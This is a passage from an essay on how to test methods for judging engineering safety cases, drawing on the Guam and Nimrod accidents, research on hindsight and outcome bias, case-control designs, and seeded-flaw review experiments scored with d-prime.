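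The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, installed the system in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles from the radar. In 1993 air traffic managers and FAA staff prepared a temporary configuration that suppressed all warnings within 54 miles. That left warnings active only in a ring one mile wide, about 4% of the original area. The change took effect in February 1995. An inspector recorded it that July as an "informational" item and asked for no action. New software in April 1996 kept the restriction, and another inspection in May 1997 missed it. In a simulation after the crash, the unrestricted system gave controllers a warning 64 seconds before impact. Investigators thought that was long enough for the controllers to alert the crew.

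Whether Guam tests a judging method depends on when the judgement was made. An assessor who accepted the system in 1990 could have been right, because the argument failed only after the settings were changed. By 1995, however, the premise that the warning system covered the approach was false, and the inspector had enough information to see that. Greenwell and Knight fault the FAA for letting airports alter their settings without checking how each change affected the safety case. A one-time assessment, however good, would not have prevented this.

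Crashes elsewhere provide an unusual check on the lesson. After a Learjet crashed on approach to Dulles airport in June 1994, investigators found wrong settings in the airport's warning system, although they did not think these had caused the crash. They recommended a national review of every value that airports could set, and the FAA reported in January 1996 that it had completed one. In January 1998 another Learjet crashed short of the runway at Houston. The minimum altitude in that airport's system was 100 feet above the ground instead of 402, the same type of error as at Dulles. The Dulles investigators had therefore identified the right place to look before the later crashes at Guam and Houston. The FAA's reviewers saw the problem at Guam but did not act on it, and they missed the one at Houston.

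Researchers could apply this test more widely by deriving a list of flaws from one group of accidents, committing to it in writing, and checking whether it picks out the safety cases involved in later accidents.

Other inquiries are less useful because they criticise safety cases without showing which claim an assessor should have rejected. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry into the 1999 rail collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, in which 31 people died. As Haddon-Cave recounts, Cullen found that safety cases were tending to become bureaucratic, that train operators relied too heavily on consultants to write them, and that many existed mainly to satisfy the regulations. One witness, a former railway inspector, complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

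### The missing comparison group

These reviews all start from systems that had accidents, so they can show that a flaw was present but not whether it is more common in those systems than in others. Haddon-Cave's evidence suggests that some flaws are no more common in systems that had accidents. He describes his twelve shortcomings as typical of military safety cases, and most of the equipment those cases cover had not crashed. Greenwell, Knight and Holloway also found flawed reasoning in all three safety cases they examined, none of which were chosen because of an accident.

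Suppose that a certain flaw appears in 90% of the safety cases that preceded accidents. An inquiry that kept finding it would reasonably call it a major warning sign. Now suppose that it also appears in 80% of the safety cases for systems that never had an accident. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a sign occurs in one group than in the other, is

0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.1

Multiplying the prior odds of an accident by this ratio gives the odds after finding the flaw. If one system in 1,000 has a catastrophic accident during its life, finding the flaw raises the chance to about 1 in 890. A regulator who rejected every system with the flaw would turn away about 890 systems that would not have had such an accident for every accident prevented.

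Not finding the flaw would be more informative than finding it. The flaw is absent from 10% of accident cases and 20% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a system without it has about half the usual chance of an accident. But few systems would be free of it. A rarer flaw that appears in 30% of accident cases and 3% of the rest has a likelihood ratio of 10. It would be a far better warning, although a series of inquiries would mention it only a third as often as the first flaw.

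After the Guam crash, the FAA reviewed the 192 warning systems in service, which produced something close to comparison data. It found two with improper settings, about 1%, and inspection flights discovered a previously unknown zone without warnings at Florence, South Carolina. Faulty settings were therefore uncommon at airports in general. If half the airports had had them, the faulty settings at Guam would have been much weaker evidence about why that aircraft crashed. But the true share was higher than 1%, because the checks missed Houston. Comparing these figures with Guam, Dulles and Houston also can't give a likelihood ratio, since Greenwell and Knight discuss those three crashes because the settings were wrong.

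Even a perfect judging method would look imperfect in this kind of comparison, because many dangerous systems happen not to have accidents. Suppose a tenth of systems have an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the others have a rate of 1 in 10,000, and a method identifies the dangerous tenth without error. Over 30 years, that tenth would make up about 52% of the systems that have accidents and about 10% of those that do not, so the method's likelihood ratio would be only about 5.

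### A case-control study

Medical researchers face the same difficulty with rare diseases. They often use a case-control study, in which they find people who already have the disease, choose similar people who do not, and look back to see how the two groups differed. This suits rare outcomes because researchers can study existing cases instead of waiting for new ones. The same method could be applied to safety arguments.

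1. The researchers list all the accidents of a defined type in a defined period, and obtain the safety case that was in force before each one. They use all of them, since choosing the ones that inquiries made famous would favour cases with glaring flaws.
2. For each accident they select one or more systems that had none, matched by industry, age, regulator and amount of use. Matching by developer as well, where possible, would help to separate good arguments from the general competence of the people who wrote them.
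3. They remove names, dates and anything written after the accident, and shuffle the documents.
4. They fix the judging methods and the threshold for a "weak" verdict in advance, and write down how they will analyse the results.
5. Reviewers who do not know the outcomes grade every document. Separate groups can use an overall verdict, a staged review and a calculated score.
6. Only then do the researchers reveal the outcomes and work out how much more often each method called the accident cases weak.

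Hiding the outcome from reviewers matters because knowing it makes flaws easier to see, a bias psychologists have measured in experiments. This would be difficult here because British safety engineers would recognise the Nimrod even without its name, so the researchers might need to use lesser-known accidents or reviewers from other industries. They could check whether the outcomes stayed hidden by asking each reviewer to guess which systems had accidents.

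Comparing safety cases that preceded accidents with others would take far less data than counting accidents in service. If reviewers using a method judge 50% of the accident cases weak but only 10% of the others, about 20 safety cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a flaw that appears in 90% of accident cases and 80% of the others would take about 200 in each group. An industry-wide effort could realistically collect 20, and a method whose usefulness cannot be detected with a few dozen accidents is unlikely to help a regulator much.

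Obtaining the documents is the greater obstacle. Greenwell and colleagues surveyed publicly available safety arguments and found eight, in six fields, from commuter rail to radioactive waste. In *Reducing Our Ignorance* (2011), Holloway and Johnson called for retrospective studies of existing methods and standards as used in practice, and for ways to make the safety arguments for public systems available. A regulator that receives every safety case in its industry could avoid much of the problem by running the study itself.

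None of the accident reviews described above has a control group, and Graydon and Holloway found that supporters of confidence scores seldom study the historical record. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, specialists in safety cases, point out in a paper that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective and worth their cost.

Like any accident record, the study would leave out the safety cases that regulators rejected, so it could not show how a method rates the weakest arguments.

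### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes more broadly from the Nimrod accident that safety cases themselves encourage the error. She sets out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that several of them echo Haddon-Cave's, including confirmation bias, in which a team whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes* (2014), the safety engineer Andrew Rae summarised her further argument that the regulator who reads the case slips into the same way of thinking when it should act as an adversary.

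Leveson would instead have the regulator prescribe a process. In the same discussion, Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, wrote that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody selects which information to give the regulator or leaves out negative evidence. This is only partly convincing. Prescribed tests limit selective reporting, but engineers must still decide which hazards to test for and whether an odd result matters. At Guam, an inspector recorded the disabled warnings during a prescribed inspection and did not object.

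The Nimrod fits her account in one respect. The people who wrote the safety case expected a favourable answer, and the "safe anyway" assumption is what confirmation bias would produce. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* goes further, reporting that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave listed the outsourced safety case as one of seven steps to the loss, and he thought such documents had lulled people into a false sense of security. But the design flaws dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and regulations did not require safety cases for military aircraft until September 2002. Whatever checks the RAF had relied on until then had also missed the flaws. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended keeping safety cases, renaming them "risk cases", and having the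 armed services and their regulator write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

The fullest published answer to Leveson is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written in 2011 and revised in 2014. Wilkinson, a former offshore regulator, helped develop the British safety case regime and led the development of Australia's offshore safety regulator, so he is defending a system he helped build. He calls the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and objects to how much weight Leveson gives it. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says the British and Australian regimes stress rigorous challenge by the regulator for that reason. He adds that many of her recommendations are already standard there.

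Other engineers doubted the diagnosis. In a thread titled *NYTimes*, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case rules, and saw no systematic bias. These are impressions, and people in an industry would find it hard to notice a bias they all share. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. Habli and colleagues reject some of Leveson's objections as based on false premises, but regard the one about confirmation bias as credible.

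Both sides have also appealed to accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did, so they cannot show what the regime changed. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims the opposite of Leveson, that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and stopped once safety cases were introduced. Neither claim has a comparison group. Offshore operators changed a great deal after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and a run of years without a disaster is weak evidence when disasters are rare.

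Wilkinson also cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety case rules improve the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Leveson's critique tends to overlook this benefit. However, the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, so it does not show that the resulting documents deserved the confidence that assessors placed in them.

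Defenders of safety cases can fairly blame the Nimrod accident on poor practice, because the people responsible plainly did not do what a safety case requires. But if every safety case that precedes an accident is afterwards judged a bad one, no accident can count against the method. Defenders could avoid this by writing down what a properly made safety case looks like and having masked reviewers sort existing ones by that standard before anyone compares their safety records. Haddon-Cave's principles for risk cases, which include being succinct, home-grown and proportionate, are nearly specific enough to try. Leveson's side would have to be equally specific. She claims that assessors wrongly accept dangerous systems more often under safety cases than under prescribed processes, and a single inquiry into an aircraft that had only one of the two cannot settle that.

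## How knowing the outcome biases a reviewer

Suppose the hospital pump's safety case contains the sentence "Staff will recharge the battery between patients." A reviewer reads the safety case in March, thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flat battery will ever kill a patient, and recommends approval. In September a patient dies because the battery ran flat, and the reviewer rereads the safety case.

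The reviewer may now feel that the death was always likely and that any careful reader in March would have put the chance at 1 in 50. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once one knows it happened. Or the reviewer may still think that 1 in 1,000 was the right estimate in March, but rate the approval as a bad decision because a patient died. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, an article on negligence law, the two biases together lead people to judge earlier conduct more harshly than they would if they did not know about the accident.

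Everyone who reviewed the Nimrod and Guam safety arguments knew what had happened to the aircraft. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgements, mostly in studies of students and in a few studies of professionals.

### Estimates of likelihood

Baruch Fischhoff did the first well-known experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that they were inspired by psychologist Paul Meehl's essay on why he did not attend case conferences. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes the design. Several hundred students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Before estimating, some students read only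 the account, while others also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened. Different groups read different outcomes, so most of these sentences were false.

| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without the extra sentence | Average estimate by students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
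| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them the students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds on average, and the effect was greater for outcomes that the other students had thought unlikely. Major accidents are usually events that somebody rated as very unlikely. But none of Fischhoff's outcomes had a starting probability below 6%, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is for a risk of one in a million.

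The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who did not know the outcome rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who read that the British had won rated it 5.8, presumably because the lesson now seemed to explain the victory. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

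A student who learns how a war ended might reasonably revise an estimate, because the outcome is evidence about the two sides. To separate this from bias, Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know it. The average effect fell only slightly, to 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. The students could not undo the outcome's influence on their own judgement, and they credited other people with foresight those people did not have. A reviewer who asks what a competent assessor should have seen in March is also trying to set aside a known outcome.

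Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports a close replication with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In a second replication, 608 participants judged the results of scientific experiments, and the effect was 0.40. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, both in studies that also examined symptoms of depression. Hundreds of papers have reported hindsight bias in many settings, so the failures are better evidence that its size varies than that it does not exist. Anyone who wants to correct for it in reviews of safety cases would have to measure its size in those reviews.

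### Grades for decisions

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, wanted to show that outcomes affect how people rate a decision even when everyone agrees on the risk. In their first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. The man recovered in one version and died in the other. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

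The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had also shown the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successful decisions higher on average.

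In a later experiment with 111 students, the better decision sometimes led to a loss. Students imagined a partner who twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, and a red card won $20 each time. One deck was half red, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix of red and black cards. Some students read that the partner first drew a red card from the mystery deck, then switched to the half-red deck and won again. Others read that the partner first drew a black card from the mystery deck, then switched and lost again.

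A red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck and a black card is a reason to leave it, so the losing partner had made the better switch. But after reading about the winning partner, 13 students became more willing to let that partner choose for them and one became less willing. After reading about the losing partner, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A regulator who judged reviewers by what happened to the systems they approved could make the same mistake and trust a lucky reviewer more than a careful one.

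The effect is larger when people see only one outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people online read about the heart operation, and each was told a single outcome. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. The study used only one scenario, but its design is closer to an accident review, where reviewers also see only one outcome.

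Most of these participants, unlike the students in 1988, thought that the outcome ought to count. The 44 who said it should not still gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. In an accident review, then, some reviewers will think it right to mark an argument down because people died, and those who think it wrong may still do it.

### Professionals and precautions

Knowing the outcome biases professional reviewers as well as students, despite their greater expertise. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. For each case they wrote a second version that described the same care but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. Each reviewer saw only one version of each case. The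 severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by about 30 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by about as much.

Since 1985 American anaesthetists had been studying malpractice claims to find out what caused injuries and how often substandard care was to blame. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains that these findings depended on the opinions of independent reviewers, so the investigators ran the experiment to learn how biased those opinions were. A collection of reviewed safety cases would depend on its reviewers in the same way. Every patient in the experiment was injured, so the results also show that the severity of an injury alone can change a verdict. An argument that preceded 200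 deaths might look worse than an identical one that preceded two.

Doctors do not always respond this way. Researchers surveyed primary care doctors about malpractice cases and asked whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's symptoms made a large difference to the answers, but changing what later happened to the patient made little. The outcome may have had less influence because the question about referral was more specific than a general question about appropriate care. If so, a reviewer who answers narrow questions about a safety argument should be less biased than one who gives an overall verdict, but that would need testing.

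Legal psychologists have studied a question closer to safety engineering, which is whether an organisation should have paid for a precaution. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a city's new drawbridge. Ice and debris could collect under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. Employing someone to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so the precaution was worthwhile if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge.

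Students in the foresight group acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to employ the operator. Students in the hindsight group heard almost the same evidence as jurors, after a flood that an operator would have prevented. The law required the jurors to make the same cost comparison as the committee, using what the city knew at the time. Only 24% of the committee members wanted to employ the operator, but 57.7% of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so.

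The setting may account for part of the gap, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. The experiment also can't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet caused harm, in which case the jurors might have been nearer the truth. But the jurors were supposed to work out what a reasonable city would have decided beforehand, and their verdicts did not match the choices of people who faced that decision.

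### How the biases would distort a set of accident cases

Researchers who want to improve a judging method might collect safety cases that preceded accidents, record the flaws in each, and make a checklist of the most common ones. If the people who record the flaws know about the accidents, the record will contain errors that favour the checklist.

Reviewers who know the outcome will read ambiguous passages as flaws. Before the pump killed anyone, "Staff will recharge the battery between patients" was an ordinary statement about how a hospital works, but afterwards it looks like a claim without evidence. Knowing the outcome changes how relevant the sentence seems, as it did for the officers' caution in Fischhoff's experiment.

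Reviewers who know the outcome will also give too much weight to whatever is nearest the cause. A reviewer who knows about the battery will go straight to that sentence and may pay little attention to the bench test that used the wrong air detector, although the wrong detector might have been the worse flaw and caused no harm only by luck. Baron and Hershey found some evidence of this shift in attention. Students judging a doctor's decision to operate gave more importance to the arguments for operating when the operation had succeeded than when the patient had died. The pattern did not appear when the patient had made the decision, so shifts of attention explain at most part of the bias.

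Finally, they will fault the argument for leaving out something that only the accident revealed. Suppose the battery failed because a new cleaning fluid had corroded its contacts, and no engineer knew the fluid could do this. The reviewer would probably record "incomplete list of hazards". The students who guessed what others had foreseen made the same error when they assumed uninformed people would have seen what they saw. Investigators also tend to forget how confusing the work was at the time. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes David Woods and colleagues, who warned that knowing the outcome makes the correct choice "seem crystal clear".

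A simple calculation shows how such errors would flatter the checklist. Suppose researchers have 50 safety cases that preceded accidents and 50 that did not, and the flaw they are interested in is reliance on staff behaviour without evidence. It is plainly present in 20 cases in each group. Another 15 in each group contain an ambiguous sentence like the one about the battery. The flaw is therefore equally common in both groups and useless as a warning sign. But reviewers who know the outcomes count the ambiguous sentences as flaws in the accident cases and give the other cases the benefit of the doubt. They record the flaw in 35 accident cases and 20 others, a likelihood ratio of

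(35 / 50) / (20 / 50) = 1.75

A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the flaw would go on the checklist. The usual guard against false patterns, developing a method on half the data and testing it on the other half, would not help because the same reviewers coded both halves, and the flaw would pass again. But a regulator reading a new safety case doesn't know whether an accident will follow and can't use that knowledge to interpret ambiguous sentences, so in practice the ratio would go back to 1 and the flaw would not predict accidents.

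Here the outcome influences the recorded prediction, whereas in the 1941 study of shock therapy the prediction influenced the recorded outcome. The error would probably also favour whichever judging method leaves the reviewer most discretion. Knowing the outcome can change an overall verdict a great deal, but it can hardly change a count of claims that have no supporting evidence. Comparing the two methods on such data could therefore make the overall verdict look better only because its users knew the outcomes.

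### Remedies

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome hardly helps, as Fischhoff's students showed. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier work and found that people showed just as much hindsight bias when researchers warned them about it, urged them to try harder, made the task more relevant to them, or paid them for unbiased answers.

Asking people to consider other outcomes has worked better, but only under certain conditions. In the successful experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski describe, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened, or list the facts that supported each possible outcome. This reduced the bias without eliminating it. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a milder version. The judge reminded a second group of jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently, but they didn't have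 to write anything down. Of these jurors, 56.0% held the city liable, against 57.7% of those who heard no such advice. A reviewer of the pump's safety case should therefore have to write out, before grading it, how the pump could have served its whole life without a death, and which passages in the document would have made that seem likely.

Aiyer and colleagues also describe a study by Sezer and colleagues, who found that outcome bias weakened when people considered the decision makers' intentions before grading the decision. For a safety case, that might mean first reading the assessor's reasons for accepting it. Those reasons must come from documents written at the time, because an assessor who testifies after an accident that "I always had doubts about that battery" may sincerely misremember. In another of Fischhoff's studies, people estimated in advance the chances of various events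 on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked to recall their estimates weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

Hiding the outcome is the only remedy that removes the cause of hindsight bias. Some legal scholars have proposed dividing trials so that jurors decide whether a defendant was careless before they learn what happened, and Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to eradicate the bias. They also saw that it would be hard to do. Jurors can guess from the fact of a trial that something went wrong, and a reviewer who receives a pile of old safety cases from an accident research project will make a similar guess.

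This is why the set of cases needs to include systems that had no accident. If half the cases are of that kind, a suspicious reviewer will still look harder for flaws than a regulator would, and will probably call too many arguments weak. The share of arguments called weak would then be a poor guide to how often the method would reject real applications. But the reviewer will be equally suspicious of both groups, so the comparison between them remains fair.

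Restricting the file to documents that existed when the assessor accepted the argument removes inquiry reports, later corrections and testimony, but hindsight can still bias the choice of documents. An archivist who knows about the flat battery may include every memo that mentions batteries and leave out hundreds about other components. Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor described the same problem with the warnings before the attack, which seemed obvious afterwards but had been buried among many other signals at the time. The file should therefore be complete, or someone who does not know the outcome should choose the documents by a rule applied equally to every case.

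Famous accidents are hard to disguise by any of these means. Asking reviewers to guess which systems had accidents is an imperfect check of the disguise, because a good reviewer may guess correctly from the weakness of the argument, and judging that weakness is the skill being tested. Asking whether they recognise the system, and what they recognise it from, would be more informative.

Redaction can also remove information that a reviewer needs, because the setting described in a safety case often identifies the system. If an editor removes the hospital, the ward and the model of pump, a reviewer can no longer judge whether the staff there could be expected to recharge batteries between patients. The reviewer might then call the argument weak only because those details are missing, or overlook a flaw that depended on the setting. Researchers could measure these effects by giving some reviewers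 the redacted version and others the full version of an obscure case that neither group would recognise.

Researchers could also copy the design of Caplan and colleagues. Two groups of safety engineers would read the same safety case, one with a note that the system later had a serious accident and the other with a note that it had a clean record. The difference between their grades would be the effect of the note. This experiment needs no real accidents, and it would show how much hindsight affects published reviews of accident cases. The researchers would have to tell the reviewers afterwards that one of the notes was invented.

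### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

An accident can be good evidence about an argument. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result is a reasonable sign of a bad decision when the person judging it cannot see what the decision maker knew, as with space shuttle accidents. If an inquiry has only the ten-page summary of a safety case, an accident is a reason to suspect that the missing evidence was poor. If the inquiry has the whole file, the accident adds much less evidence about the assessor's reasoning, and any further penalty is likely to be outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments had all the information that the doctors had, so the outcome's effect on their judgments was bias.

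According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, judges must often make the same distinction when deciding whether an outcome is evidence of how good a decision was, and they have done so inconsistently because courts have not treated outcomes as a separate category of evidence.

An accident can also legitimately lower confidence in a stated risk, sometimes by a great deal. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, and the system fails in its first year. A reviewer had previously been 99% sure of the figure, with a 1% suspicion that the true chance was one in 1,000. The probability that the suspicion was correct is now

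(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

The reviewer is right to conclude that the figure was probably wrong, but it would be hindsight bias to conclude that the 1% suspicion should have been 91% before the accident. The accident is strong evidence against the claim, but much weaker evidence that the assessor was unjustified in believing it.

Reviewers are also right to let outcomes guide their next decision. If one hospital's staff forgot to recharge the pump, a reviewer should be more sceptical when the same claim appears in another manufacturer's safety case. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unknown deck, where each card reveals something about the deck. An accident whose probability everyone already knew reveals nothing new, just like a card drawn from a deck one has already checked.

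Courts and the public may infer too much from a single outcome. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review of research on hindsight bias, describes the case of L'Aquila, Italy, where officials and scientists assessed the earthquake risk six days before a quake killed about 300 people in 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, and an appeal court later acquitted the scientists. Some earthquakes will follow even the best assessments, so no one could conclude from the quake alone that this one was careless. That would require evidence of what the group knew and what it told people.

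A reviewer who lowers a safety argument's grade because the system crashed may be reasoning well, but the lower grade spoils a test of the judging method. The test requires the grade to be an independent forecast of the outcome, and here the crash counts both as the outcome to predict and as part of the prediction. An accident investigator should use everything that is known, including the outcome, but reviewers whose grades will be used to validate a method should not learn the outcome until they have submitted their grades.

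## Seeded-flaw experiments with human reviewers

In a seeded-flaw experiment, researchers take sound safety arguments, insert a defect into some of them, and ask reviewers to judge them all without telling them which are flawed. For example, some reviewers might read the hospital pump's argument with a bench test of the right air detector, while others read the same argument with a test of the wrong model. Hindsight cannot distort these reviews because there has been no accident.

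Such experiments would test human review, which nearly everyone in the field depends on. All 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* named review as a way of gaining confidence, though one thought that people put "more store than I'm comfortable with" on it.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of flawed arguments that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean arguments that the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d-prime:

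d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. The formula comes from a simple model in which every argument arouses some doubt in the reader, flawed arguments arouse more on average, and the reader objects when the doubt passes a threshold. If doubt follows a normal curve of the same width for flawed and unflawed arguments, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

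Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flawed arguments and 100 clean ones, and flags 80 of the flawed and 10 of the clean. Then d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A reviewer who could not tell the two kinds apart would flag both equally often and have a d′ of 0.

Another reviewer with the same d′ might object only when in strong doubt, and flag 2% of the clean arguments and 53% of the flawed ones. This reviewer finds far fewer flaws but is just as good at telling flawed arguments from clean ones. A judging method could likewise change only how often assessors object. If a staged review prompts them to object more often, hits and false alarms will both rise, and an experiment that counted only hits would make this look like better judgement.

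Regulators also want to know what share of a reviewer's alarms are correct, which depends on how common flawed arguments are. The table applies the first reviewer's rates to 1,000 arguments.

| Share of arguments with a flaw | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

With flaws in 5% of arguments, seven alarms in ten are mistaken. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads to a second look, but harmful if it leads to a rejection. The reviewer's approvals are more reliable, since only 10 of the 865 arguments that pass (about 1%) have a flaw.

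Many inspection experiments use a single long document with dozens of defects, and nobody can count the places where a defect could have been but was not. Researchers therefore report recall (the hit rate) and precision (the share of reported flaws that are real). *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) scores reviewers this way against a list of 48 known flaws. Precision depends on how many flaws the document contains, so precision measured on a document full of planted flaws will overstate precision on a document with one.

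### Experiments on safety arguments

There is very little evidence of this kind, and no published experiment appears to have given assessors whole safety arguments, some with planted flaws and some without, and reported both hits and false alarms. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, say the evidence for the value of safety cases in general is poor. They attribute this partly to the lack of public examples, companies' inability to share data, and the time and labour such research takes.

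The closest experiment used NASA's safety rules for computers that control hazards on the International Space Station. One rule requires such a computer to start up in a known, safe state. A reader could take this to mean only that the state must be safe once start-up is complete, but the rule is also meant to cover the time during start-up. Kakimoto, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Explication and evaluation of general safety requirements using GSN*, wrote out such unstated meanings as diagrams in GSN, Kelly's notation for safety arguments. They then asked 20 technical staff of Japan's space agency to review an invented hazard report that contained errors. Ten had the diagrams, and the other ten had only the text of the rules.

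The reviewers had up to 40 minutes to find and correct the errors in four problems. Those with the diagrams solved 2.4 on average and the others 1.9, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Those with the diagrams also took longer, 38.4 minutes against 33.7. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. The English abstract gives 23% and the Japanese abstract 26%, while one table gives the diagram group's average as 2.78, which would make the gain 46%.

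The reviewers without diagrams did worse but rated their own work more highly. Their ratings were also only weakly correlated with their scores (−0.25 for finding errors and 0.15 for correcting them), while the correlations in the diagram group were 0.55 and 0.66. With ten people in each group, only the 0.66 is larger than chance would easily produce, so this is weak evidence that the diagrams helped reviewers know how well they had done. The result is worth trying to repeat because a regulator deciding whether a review was thorough often has only the reviewer's own opinion to rely on.

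The experiment tested whether clearer rules help people check a document against them. This differs from reviewing a safety argument because the diagrams showed the rules rather than the argument under review. Kakimoto and colleagues also did not count false alarms, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results.

Other experiments on notation have studied writing and comprehension more than flaw detection. Hobbs tested whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi compared how well 61 professionals, with an average of nine years' experience, understood security risk assessments in tables and in diagrams. Earlier experiments with master's students had favoured tables over icon-based diagrams. These comprehension results may not carry over to finding flaws, because a reviewer can understand an argument without noticing what it leaves out.

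Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, proposed experiments that would come closer. He examines translating safety arguments into symbolic logic so that software can check the reasoning. Software can detect formal fallacies, which are errors in an argument's form, such as assuming the conclusion, but not informal fallacies, which depend on what the words mean. Graydon shows this with a short program that proves that the fictional Desert Bank is next to a river, because it is a bank and banks are next to rivers, a mistake a human reader sees at once.

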